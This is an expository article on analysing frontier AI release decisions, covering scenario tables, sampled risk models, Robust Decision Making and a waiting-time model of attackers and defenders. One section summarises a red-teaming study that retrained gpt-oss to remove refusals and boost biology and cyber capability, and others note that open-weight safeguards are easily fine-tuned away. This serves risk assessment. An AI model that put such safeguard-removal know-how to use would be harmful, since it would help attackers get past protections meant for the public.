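# Scenario analysis and probabilistic risk models for choosing how to release frontier AI models

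## The release decision and two ways to analyse it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose abilities match or come close to the best that exist. A company that has trained one must decide who may use it and in what form. Its release options are to keep the model in-house, give access to a few chosen users, sell access to the public, or publish the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) for anyone to download. The choice is hard because the same skill often has both helpful and harmful uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and those who break into it.

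Analysts don't know how much harm each release option would cause, so they compare the options using one of two methods. In deterministic scenario analysis, they fix several complete sets of assumptions, called conditional scenarios, and work out the outcome of every option under each. They report the results side by side and make no claim about how likely any scenario is. In a sampled risk model, they put probability distributions on the uncertain inputs, draw values from them thousands of times, and compare the options by the resulting distributions of harm.

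### What a developer can still do after release

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, break an access decision into three parts: who gets access, to which part of the model, and what they may do with it. Researchers group the many possible arrangements differently. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels, from a system that outsiders may not know exists to one with every component public. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of the release choice, uses four: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The table keeps Commey's distinctions, adds full withholding, and separates vetted users from the paying public. An API lets customers send requests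 to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

| Release option | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Its own internal use | Everything | Nothing is outside, unless someone steals the weights |
| Vetted access, hosted | The requests of approved users | Filters, limits, the user list, the model | Any user's access, or the service |
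| Defender-first window, hosted | The requests of selected defenders until public release | Recipients and safeguards until public release | Access until public release; after that, it depends on the form of release |
| Public API | Requests, but little of what customers do with the answers | Filters, rate limits, the model version | Any account, or the service |
| Open weights with default safeguards | Indirect signs, such as modified copies on public sites | Later versions only, which users may ignore | Further downloads from cooperating sites, but no existing copy |
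| Minimally restricted open weights | The same indirect signs | Later versions only | Further downloads from cooperating sites, but no existing copy |

Release options differ most sharply between a public API and open weights. While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. It loses these controls over any copy that someone downloads. Two arrangements that both sound restricted can differ in the same way. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, recommend both sandboxes, where researchers work with a model without access to the weights, and downloads for credentialed researchers only. The developer can close a sandbox but can't recall downloaded weights, and Solaiman calls gated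 downloads unreliable because an approved person can send the weights to someone else.

Providers have less control over a hosted model than the table suggests. Users share credentials and screens. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards if the provider lets them fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own examples. Closing an account also does not take back answers the model has already given.

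Once a model's weights are open, the only remaining safeguards are those released with it, and they are weak. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write those examples. One skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for people with no skill to download. Commey argues that open weights with default safeguards are still worth distinguishing from minimally restricted ones because the defaults deter casual misuse, even if they do nothing against a determined group and add some friction for legitimate users. Better protection has to come earlier in development. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

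The options therefore differ in reversibility as well as in harm. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any later date, but can never withdraw them once they are public. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer can ask distribution sites to stop serving the files, but existing copies survive and users can share them peer to peer. A company that starts with an API can study a year of use before deciding whether to publish the weights. If a calculation gives two options equal harm, the reversible one is still better, provided the company would act on what it learned.

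Open release also removes some of the information that would reveal a mistake. Kembery and colleagues argue that once people run a model privately, decision-makers know less about who uses it and for what. Commey models the permanence of copies as a one-time loss, separate from ordinary misuse. Commey also allows for one-time losses when access is restricted, for instance from a breach at the provider or political capture, so open weights are not the only option that can cause permanent harm.

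### What a release adds

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. Marginal risk depends on the available substitutes, meaning other models or routes that give an actor a comparable capability. If attackers already have a good substitute, a release adds little to what they can do. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse in 2024 and found that past studies had mostly not assessed marginal risk clearly.

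One difficulty is agreeing on what to compare a new model with. An analyst who compares a new open model with web search and one who compares it with last month's open model can both be right and still report very different numbers. Zhang makes the general point that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. The baseline can also change with each release. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 2 per cent over the one before, every increase looks negligible, but together they raise the risk by 22 per cent. Tse and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation and ask developers to review the trend as well as the single release.

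Harm still occurs when a developer withholds a model, so the analyst has to estimate it as for any other option. Attackers turn to substitutes where they have them, and defenders who lack a substitute have to manage without the model.

### Three questions about risk

The standard definition comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, two consultants who drew many of their examples from nuclear power, proposed that a risk analysis is an answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? They wrote the answer as a set of triplets,

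R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)},

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage. They objected to the common formula "probability times consequence", because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. In a footnote they removed the probabilities and called what remained, H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}, the hazard.

That footnote describes deterministic scenario analysis rather well. The analyst lists what can happen, works out what follows and leaves the likelihood column blank. An analyst with a sampled risk model fills in all three. (The word "scenario" shifts slightly between the two settings. For Kaplan and Garrick it is what may follow from a chosen action. A conditional scenario in release analysis is a set of assumptions that stays fixed while the analyst runs every option through it.)

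A developer may have to choose between vetted access and open weights without knowing whether attackers will soon get an equally good substitute for the model. In this example, with invented numbers, vetted access leads to 2 units of harm and open weights to 10 if no substitute appears. If one does appear, vetted access leads to 9, because attackers are equipped and most defenders are not, and open weights lead to 7. A scenario analysis ends with those four numbers, which show that the less harmful option depends on whether a substitute appears.

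For a sampled model the analyst also needs a probability that the substitute appears, say 30 per cent. About 3,000 of 10,000 draws then contain the substitute. Average harm is 4.1 under vetted access and 9.1 under open weights, and vetted access does better in about 70 per cent of the draws. Vetted access therefore ranks above open weights, but this ranking depends on the assumed 30 per cent. A real model would draw many inputs at once but work the same way.

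Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that scenarios without estimates of likelihood and harm cannot support real trade-offs. The example supports them on likelihood, since its four numbers aren't enough to choose an option without a probability or a decision rule. But the claim is too strong in general, because the likelihoods would not have mattered if vetted access had come out lower in both scenarios.

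Both methods can miss scenarios that nobody thought of. When critics raised this objection to reactor studies, Kaplan and Garrick replied that it applies equally to every alternative, including not building the reactor, and so favours none of them by itself. The objection applies to withholding a model too. Kaplan and Garrick also suggested adding an "other" category to the list of scenarios, with its own probability, which is possible only in an analysis that uses probabilities.

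### When a single probability has no good basis

The clearest case is a lack of historical data. To estimate how often a turbine will trip at a particular plant, Kaplan and Garrick use general engineering knowledge, the record of similar plants and the plant's own history. For a new AI capability, the last two sources provide almost no data. Touzet and colleagues list this lack of historical data among the main reasons for uncertainty about AI risk, along with outsiders' lack of access to the models and the difficulty of interpreting systems that nobody designed part by part.

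Expert judgement can fill the gap, but experts' estimates may differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 3,200. The choice of averaging rule therefore changes the result by a factor of about sixteen.

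Attackers who lose access look for another route, and how hard they look depends on what the developer did. Commey models this by letting sophisticated adversaries choose how much effort to spend on finding a substitute under restriction. The probability of an attack therefore depends partly on the release option, so an analyst cannot estimate it once and apply it to every row of the table.

Kaplan and Garrick would not have accepted any of this as a reason to give up on probability. They defined probability as a degree of confidence, and argued that when data are insufficient there is "nothing else one can do but use probability." They are right that anyone can state a number, but other people may not have reason to accept it. They held that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same figure, but when evidence is this thin, the figure depends heavily on each person's starting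 assumptions. A sampled model eases this problem by using a distribution instead of a single value. The analyst must still defend the distribution's shape and limits, and elicited probabilities also have critics.

Chance variation is the uncertainty that would remain even if everybody knew that attackers succeed four times a year on average, because some years would have two successes and others seven. Epistemic uncertainty is not knowing whether the average is four or forty, and evidence can narrow it. Kaplan and Garrick separated the two by using "frequency" only for the result of repeated trials and then putting a probability distribution over the unknown frequency. A model that uses random sampling can do the same by first drawing an average, then drawing the year's count based on that average.

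Disagreement about the model itself is harder to handle. Commey assumes that an actor either has an adequate substitute or does not, and that different actors acquire theirs independently. Someone who thinks that substitutes come in degrees, or that a single leak would equip everyone at once, wants different formulas. Widening a parameter range (the lowest and highest values that the analyst allows for an input) will not address their objection.

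Tse and colleagues say that estimates of remaining risk are less certain for open weights than for a model behind a controlled API, because the risk from open weights depends heavily on whether safeguards will survive further training by outsiders.

### Ranking options and judging a risk acceptable

Judging whether a risk is acceptable means comparing a level of harm with a limit. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which regulators compare a risk model's output with a tolerance threshold set in advance. When the limit is a number, the analyst needs the absolute level of risk, which is the hardest quantity to defend.

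Choosing between release options requires only knowing which ranks above which, so the sign of the difference in expected harm is enough. Let q be the chance that attackers get the substitute in the example above. Expected harm is 2 + 7q under vetted access and 10 − 3q under open weights, and the two are equal when q is 80 per cent. Below that, vetted access has the lower expected harm. Two experts who put q at 5 and 60 per cent therefore rank the options the same way, though their estimates differ twelvefold. Some unknowns don't affect the ranking at all. For example, if the damage per attack is double what the analyst assumed, all four harm figures double and the order is unchanged.

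Only unknowns that scale the risk of every option alike can be ignored when ranking the options. The chance of a substitute affects the options differently, which is why it decides the ranking. The absolute level of risk can also matter once benefits are included, because whether the research value of open weights outweighs their extra harm depends on how large that harm is. Sometimes the options have no clear order. Kaplan and Garrick plotted risk as a curve showing the chance of at least a given amount of damage, and observed that the curves of two designs can cross. For example, one release option might produce more small incidents and the other more large ones. An analyst can reduce each curve to a single number and compare those, but this loses a great deal of information.

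Kaplan and Garrick thought "acceptable risk" was a badly posed question because no risk is acceptable in isolation. They argued that people choose the option with the best mix of cost, benefit and risk, and that option's risk is the acceptable one, even if another option carries less. This advice is sound as long as the list of options is good. A company that compares only vetted access with open weights will usually choose one of them, even when withholding the model would have been better than both.

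## Working out each scenario separately

In deterministic scenario analysis, analysts first list the release options, because an option missing from the list can't rank first. They also choose outcome measures, the quantities they will work out for every option. For a model that finds software flaws, these might be successful break-ins per year, flaws repaired and revenue. Break-ins and revenue need separate tables, because adding them together would require putting a monetary value on a break-in.

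### From unknowns to a table

The next step is to list the driving uncertainties, the unknowns that could change which option does best. Many concern attackers. Zhang suggests that before any testing starts, developers specify the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The idea comes from the pre-analysis plans of medical trials, in which researchers commit to a method before they see the results.

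An example with invented numbers makes the remaining steps easier to follow. Criminals attempt 100 break-ins a year against a group of companies. Without an advanced model they succeed 5 per cent of the time. With one, they succeed 40 per cent of the time against a company that has no such model for its own defence, and 20 per cent of the time against a company that has one. Vetted access gives the model to a quarter of the companies and to no criminals. A public API reaches three quarters of the companies. Open weights reach everyone, including companies that can't send their code to an outside server. Three things are unknown:

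- Do the criminals have a substitute, such as a copy stolen from another developer?
- Do the API's safeguards hold? If they do, criminals get the model's help in one attempt out of five. If they fail, criminals get it every time.
- Do companies install repairs quickly? If they are slow, the model doesn't help them, and criminals who have a model succeed 40 per cent of the time everywhere.

Three yes-or-no unknowns give eight combinations. The table needs only six rows, because the API's safeguards make no difference once the criminals have a substitute.

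| Scenario | Break-ins under vetted access | Under a public API | Under open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute, safeguards hold, fast repairs | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| No substitute, safeguards hold, slow repairs | 5 | 12 | 40 |
| No substitute, safeguards fail, fast repairs | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| No substitute, safeguards fail, slow repairs | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Criminals have a substitute, fast repairs | 35 | 25 | 20 |
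| Criminals have a substitute, slow repairs | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Each figure comes from simple arithmetic. If the criminals have a substitute and repairs are fast, vetted access leaves 75 companies in every 100 without the model. Of every 100 attempts, the 75 on those companies succeed 40 per cent of the time and the 25 on companies with the model succeed 20 per cent of the time, which makes 30 + 5 = 35 break-ins.

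Analysts also have to check that the assumptions in each row fit together. Here, the substitute must be something only the criminals have. If anyone could download it, the companies could use it too, so a row in which only the criminals have a model would be inconsistent. With a public substitute and fast repairs, all three options would lead to about 20 break-ins, so the developer's choice would hardly matter.

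The table doesn't average the results across scenarios, because that would require a weight for each one. Vetted access leads to the fewest break-ins whenever the criminals have no substitute for the model. Open weights do best when the criminals have a substitute and companies repair quickly. A public API never does best. If its safeguards fail while repairs are fast, it does worse than open weights, because all the criminals get the model but a quarter of the companies don't.

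Varying one unknown at a time from the top row shows that a substitute makes open weights the best option and that slow repairs leave vetted access as the best option, but it misses the tie that the two produce together. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, makes the same point in a post on scenario planning and shows how fast the number of combinations grows. Two unknowns with three values each give nine scenarios. A study of EU competition law and AI listed variables with 486 combinations, too many to assess one by one, so it mostly examined the variables in isolation. Another study, by Kilian and colleagues, used 14 unknowns with 47 values in total, which give 15,116,544 scenarios. The post estimates that reasoning by hand works for up to about four to six unknowns.

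Kilian and colleagues reduced their millions of combinations to four scenarios. They surveyed experts on each unknown, then used a computer method to find values that plausibly occur together. Convergence Analysis notes that the scenarios therefore describe clusters of expert forecasts and are only as good as those forecasts. A similar problem arises in any consistency check that rules out more than plain contradictions, because an analyst who drops a combination that "would never happen" has assigned it a probability of zero.

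### Testing only the worst case

A developer can also skip most of the table and work out only the worst scenario it considers plausible. If the harm there is tolerable, it should be tolerable in milder scenarios too. OpenAI took this approach in 2025 before it published the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of language models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, observed that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence about a model that anyone can retrain. They therefore retrained the larger and more capable of the two models themselves, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

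They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could retrain an existing model but couldn't build one like gpt-oss from scratch. The team used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for successful answers, and trained gpt-oss for three purposes:

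- **Removing refusals.** They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and general ability did not suffer.
- **Biology.** They trained it to use a web browser while answering biology questions. They also had o3, an OpenAI model that customers could use only through OpenAI's servers, put errors into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.
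- **Cybersecurity.** They trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

The team compared the result with o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from a hosted model by tricking it. The comparison with o3 is therefore roughly between publishing gpt-oss and keeping a stronger model behind an API. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

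In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three of OpenAI's tests. It was worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. But the team had tested most of its open rivals without browsing. When they tested gpt-oss the same way, at least one existing open model scored at or near its level on most tests.

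The cybersecurity training had very little effect. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but that many failures on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

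Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk beyond existing open models, and OpenAI published the weights partly because of this evidence. Their comparison probably overstates the added risk, because they retrained gpt-oss but not the other open models, which an attacker could also have improved.

Their estimate of the worst case is less certain. The team acknowledges that its training data were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and that its tools were simple. It also didn't train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out earlier. That may have made little difference, since OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such filtering, did no better on biology than gpt-oss. Attackers also have more time than the testers had. The published weights will still be available as retraining methods improve, so a test with 2025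 methods doesn't set an upper limit on what someone could do with the same weights in 2027. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers set the capability levels that trigger extra precautions more conservatively for open weights than for hosted models.

Zhang cites machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can prove a system dangerous but can't prove it safe. This applies to the gpt-oss study. If the retrained model had clearly outperformed o3 and reached the High level, OpenAI would have had a strong reason not to publish. It didn't, which gave OpenAI a weaker reason to publish, because a better attacker might succeed where the testers failed.

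The study also reports test scores but no estimate of harm. To turn those scores into something like the break-ins in the table above, an analyst would need to know how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them and what damage would follow. Test scores were enough here because existing models already scored about as high, but they would not have been if gpt-oss had been well ahead of every substitute, which is when a release decision is hardest.

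### Running thousands of cases

Robust Decision Making instead covers as many scenarios as a computer can run. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, of the US research organisation RAND, set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They meant it for what they call deep uncertainty, when decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are.

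*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes Robust Decision Making as running the usual analysis backward. A conventional analyst predicts the future and then picks the plan that suits the prediction. In Robust Decision Making, the people responsible first agree on their goals, the plans open to them and the unknowns. Analysts then run a computer model of each plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and search the results for the conditions that the failures have in common. Everyone then looks at the trade-offs, changes the plans and starts again.

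RAND did this in 2007 for a water agency in Southern California whose long-range plan had ignored climate change. The analysts ran the plan through 200 cases. In 120 of them it cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency had expected, which the agency counted as failure. Three of the six unknowns explained the failures, but only in combination: at least 10 per cent less rain, at least 3 per cent less rainwater reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. The analysts then tested changes to the plan. Keeping the same early investments but reviewing supply and demand every five years, and adding measures if the gap grew too wide, cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with some extra early investment, which failed in 25 cases.

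Lempert and colleagues' second case concerned US federal terrorism insurance, which Congress was debating whether to renew. The analysts varied 17 unknowns over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners after an attack. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Under almost any other assumption about these payments, the programme saved money. Congress renewed it, and RAND says its analysis contributed a good deal to the debate.

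A plan that fails in 120 of 200 cases doesn't necessarily have a 60 per cent chance of failing, because the count depends on which cases the analysts ran. If they had included more dry futures, the plan would have failed more often. The count is safer for comparing plans, since every plan faces the same cases, but it still gives each case equal weight. A plan that fails in 25 cases could be worse than one that fails in 30 if its 25 are much more likely.

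#### Describing where an option fails

Thousands of runs are too many to read row by row, so analysts use scenario discovery to summarise where an option fails. The algorithm they use most is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It begins with a "box" that contains every run. For each unknown, it tries cutting away a thin slice of runs at the high end and at the low end. The documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a software toolkit, explains that PRIM keeps whichever cut most increases the share of failures in the box, then repeats the process on the remaining runs. If each cut removes a tenth of the remaining runs, sixteen cuts shrink 1,000 runs to about 185. The final box can be written as a rule, such as "more than 60 per cent of criminals have a substitute, and companies install most repairs within a month".

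An analyst can judge the rule by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and its density, which is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Suppose an analyst varies the break-in example over 1,000 runs, counts vetted access as failing whenever it leads to more break-ins than open weights, and finds 200 failures. The rule above picks out 180 runs, and 150 of them are failures. Coverage is 150/200, or 75 per cent, and density is 150/180, or 83 per cent. A third condition might narrow the box to 100 runs with 95 failures, which would raise density to 95 per cent but lower coverage to 47.5 per cent.

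*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench software package, shows the same trade-off. In its worked example, 89 of the 882 runs are cases of interest. The first box holds 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100 per cent and its coverage is 51 per cent. But the box limits six unknowns, more conditions than most decision-makers could keep in mind, and a looser box with two or three might be more useful to them.

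Some analysts instead use decision trees, which repeatedly split the runs on one unknown at a time. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that trees often achieve better coverage and density than PRIM, but need so many separate regions that people struggle to interpret them. The sides of PRIM's box run parallel to the axes, one for each unknown, so the box fits a diagonal boundary badly. Such a boundary arises if vetted access fails whenever the share of criminals with a substitute plus the share of fast-repairing companies exceeds some total. *REDS* (2019), a paper on improving these algorithms, mentions a variant that can tilt the box by combining unknowns, but the resulting rule is harder to put into words.

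#### Whether it works for frontier AI

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that established risk-management and hazard-analysis methods are still used relatively little on frontier AI. Several authors nevertheless recommend Robust Decision Making. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that policies built on forecasts lead either to deadlock, because people can't agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence, and proposes testing policies across hundreds of possible futures instead. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making to governments deciding which emergency capabilities to fund.

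These are proposals, and the method's record in water planning only partly carries over. RAND could build a working model of the region's water supply, with equations for how rain, storage and demand interact. For an AI model release, the equations would have to include how many attackers there are, how much the AI model helps each of them and how quickly they find substitutes. Analysts can put wide ranges on those numbers. But if the equations omit something important, such as attackers switching to a different kind of target, all 10,000 runs will omit it too. As a modest first trial, a developer could run the method on a release it made two years ago, using only what people knew at the time, and check whether the conditions the method identified were the ones that mattered.

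### Objections to the choice of scenarios

The choice of scenarios has a lot of influence over the result, even when analysts differ only in how they divide up the possibilities. Vetted access does best in four of the six rows in the table above, but it would do best in only four of eight if the table listed all eight combinations under the same assumptions. The choice of scenarios also mattered in the insurance case, where one assumption about Congress, which many people thought unrealistic, reversed the conclusion of two government bodies.

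Lempert and colleagues accept that a small set of scenarios can look arbitrary or biased, so they run many cases and use an algorithm to find the scenarios that matter. This stops the analyst from picking a few convenient stories, but the analyst still chooses the range for each unknown, the equations and the definition of failure. In the water study, a threshold of 10 per cent extra cost could have added failures to the list but not removed any. An opponent can see these choices and rerun the model with different ones, which is harder to do with a story. Committing to the assumptions before seeing any results, as Zhang proposes for attackers, would also help, because the analyst could not then adjust the attacker until the preferred option came out ahead.

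A scenario that nobody thinks of has no row in the table, and readers may take its absence as a sign that it can't happen. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category doesn't solve this, since nobody can work out the break-ins in a scenario without details. Ziosi and colleagues say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so many omissions are probably avoidable. Mengesha proposes a public registry with a shared library of scenarios, maintained by an independent panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their planned responses to each scenario. Developers would then not be choosing the scenarios used to examine their own products. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* suggests revisiting the scenario set whenever agreed warning signs appear, which catches some omissions but comes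 too late for weights that are already public.

Detailed stories also tend to seem more likely than they are. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable. If a story has five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, the whole story has about a 33 per cent chance. Psychologists use the term conjunction fallacy for the mistake of rating a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts. Kilian and colleagues gave each of their four scenarios a name and a narrative, which helps people remember them but may also make them too convincing.

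The remedy is to describe each scenario plainly, as in "at least 10 per cent less rain", so that readers don't get carried away. But planners may not take dull scenarios seriously. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, worry about planners who settle on comfortable futures that merely seem probable, and want them to prepare for demanding scenarios even when these look unlikely. A vivid story can help get people to prepare at all. It is much less useful for choosing between release options, where an exaggerated sense of one scenario's likelihood can tip the decision.

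The last objection is that leaving out probabilities doesn't stop readers from using them. Suppose a manager believes that safeguards will hold and repairs will be fast. In the table, vetted access then leads to 5 break-ins if the criminals have no substitute and 35 if they have one, while open weights lead to 20 either way. If the manager wants the fewest break-ins on average, choosing vetted access implies a belief that the criminals are less than 50 per cent likely to have a substitute. A colleague may choose open weights because she thinks they almost certainly have one. The two may argue about openness without noticing that they disagree about how likely the criminals are to have a substitute, such as a stolen copy.

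Defenders of the method fairly reply that the table helps people find out what they disagree about. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another, and here the answer is a single number. Convergence Analysis concedes that when no strategy does best in every scenario, people have to judge which group of scenarios is more likely, and it sees scenario planning as a way to find the right question for forecasters. Sometimes even that forecast isn't needed. If companies are slow to install repairs, for example, vetted access never leads to more break-ins than open weights, whatever the chance of a substitute.

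## A scenario model of four release policies

In the break-in example, the criminals either had a substitute or didn't, which ignores how long it takes to get one. A criminal group that can't copy a model today may be able to in eight months, while a small utility may need two years to find anything comparable. Commey models the release decision around these waiting times in a paper released in July 2026 and revised that October.

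In the model, a laboratory has already trained an AI system useful for both attack and defence and must choose how to release it. The four policies are controlled access (which includes both vetted users and a paid API), a defender-first window of up to two years followed by open weights with safeguards, immediate open weights with default safeguards, and immediate open weights with minimal restrictions.

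Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies or organised criminal groups, can get around a restriction by stealing the weights, training a copy on a hosted model's answers, buying access through a middleman, building their own system or downloading a foreign one. Distributed defenders, such as small utilities and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, often can't do any of these. Opportunistic users would misuse the system only if that were easy. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding mostly delays the defenders, even though it is usually justified as giving them a head start.

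### Waiting times and welfare

Sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year, and distributed defenders at a rate of δ. Both rates are constant, so anyone still searching has the same chance of success in the next month, however long they have searched. The average wait is 1/λ years for adversaries and 1/δ years for defenders. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 and δ at 0.70, which are illustrative values that don't come from data. At these rates, adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. After one year, adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of having found a substitute and defenders a 50 per cent chance.

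The welfare of a policy is

W = b/ρ − J − I.

Here b is the yearly benefit of access, including research and commercial use, and ρ is a yearly discount rate that gives later years less weight. A steady benefit of b in every future year is worth b/ρ today. J is the discounted total of harm, and I is a one-off, irreversible loss, such as the permanent risk from copied weights. The baseline sets ρ at 0.35, a high rate at which harm a year away counts for 70 per cent of its size and harm five years away for 17 per cent.

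Part of J is ordinary misuse by opportunists, which continues every year. The rest comes from the contest between sophisticated adversaries and defenders, and depends on the gap between how much the system helps each side. Defenders gain more when more of them have access, because Commey assumes that one defender's work also protects others. With no gap, the baseline curve gives harm of 0.43 a year. A gap of 1 in the attackers' favour raises it to 1.11, and the same gap in the defenders' favour lowers it to 0.11, so a lead for attackers adds more harm than an equal lead for defenders removes. Commey replaces the curve with a straight line to get results that can be worked out by hand.

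W measures welfare for society, but a laboratory's own interests can push it toward either restriction or open release. Restriction protects subscription revenue even when it doesn't delay any attackers. Open release can make a laboratory's system the industry standard while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

The waiting times are random, but Commey uses formulas to average over them exactly. Each complete set of inputs therefore gives one welfare figure per policy, so this is a deterministic scenario analysis even though the model includes probabilities.

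### Which side a restriction favours

Open weights give both sides the system on the first day. Under controlled access, each side waits for its substitute. The chance that the adversaries are still without one at time t is e^(−λt). Multiplying this by the discount weight e^(−ρt) and adding up over all future time gives 1/(λ + ρ), the discounted number of years that they go without. The defenders go without for 1/(δ + ρ). The difference is the access advantage that restriction gives the adversaries:

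1/(δ + ρ) − 1/(λ + ρ) = (λ − δ) / [(λ + ρ)(δ + ρ)].

The adversaries' advantage is positive whenever λ is larger than δ, a situation Commey calls access inversion. With the baseline values, defenders go without access for 0.95 discounted years and adversaries for 0.77, an advantage of 0.18 years, or a little over two months. If λ is smaller than δ, adversaries go without access for longer than defenders, as supporters of restriction intend.

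A laboratory may also ask how much capability release adds to each side by a certain date. Suppose the system is worth q to an actor that has it. Without release, the actor has found a substitute by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Release therefore adds

q × e^(−λt),

which is largest for actors that are unlikely to find a substitute by themselves. If both sides find the system equally useful, and adversaries are slow (λ = 0.2) while defenders are quick (δ = 1.5), release adds 0.819 to the adversaries after one year and 0.223 to the defenders. That is 3.7 times as much for the adversaries, a strong reason for caution. Reversing the speeds doesn't always reverse the result, because usefulness matters too. With λ = 2 and δ = 0.5, but a system five times as useful to adversaries, release adds 0.677 to the adversaries and 0.607 to the defenders.

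The choice of date can also reverse the result of the comparison, even with the same inputs. In the baseline, the system is worth 1.10 to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders. Adversaries gain more until about seven months after release, and defenders gain more after that, because by then more adversaries would have had a substitute anyway.

### When release overtakes control

Let G be the welfare of open release minus the welfare of controlled access, and let A be the yearly harm that sophisticated adversaries do with the system. Under the straight-line version of harm, λ affects G in only one way. Open release equips the adversaries immediately, whatever λ is. Controlled access holds them back only until they find a substitute, and they have one for a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of discounted time. So

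G(λ) = G(0) + (A/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ).

G(0) is the comparison if adversaries never found a substitute, and it is negative when control would then be better. G rises with λ towards G(0) + A/ρ. If that limit is positive, G crosses zero once, at the rate

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ), where θ = −ρG(0)/A.

λ* is the value of λ above which release becomes better than control. θ is the fraction of discounted time during which adversaries must have a substitute before release is as good as control.

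With invented values of A = 1 and G(0) = −2, and with ρ = 0.35, θ is 0.7 and λ* is 0.82. Release is then better if adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 15 months on average. If G(0) is −2.5 instead, the cut-off drops to about five months. At −3 there is no cut-off, because control is better however quickly adversaries would find a substitute. A laboratory that is unsure about misuse by opportunists, which affects G(0), will therefore be very unsure about the cut-off.

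Faster substitution favours release because λ affects this formula only through how long control works. The formula is more useful for showing what sets the threshold λ*. One factor is the extra protection from having many defenders. Wider participation lowers λ* as long as open release, after allowing for the friction that safeguards cause, reaches more defenders than controlled access does. In the baseline, the values are 0.87 for open release and 0.12 for controlled access.

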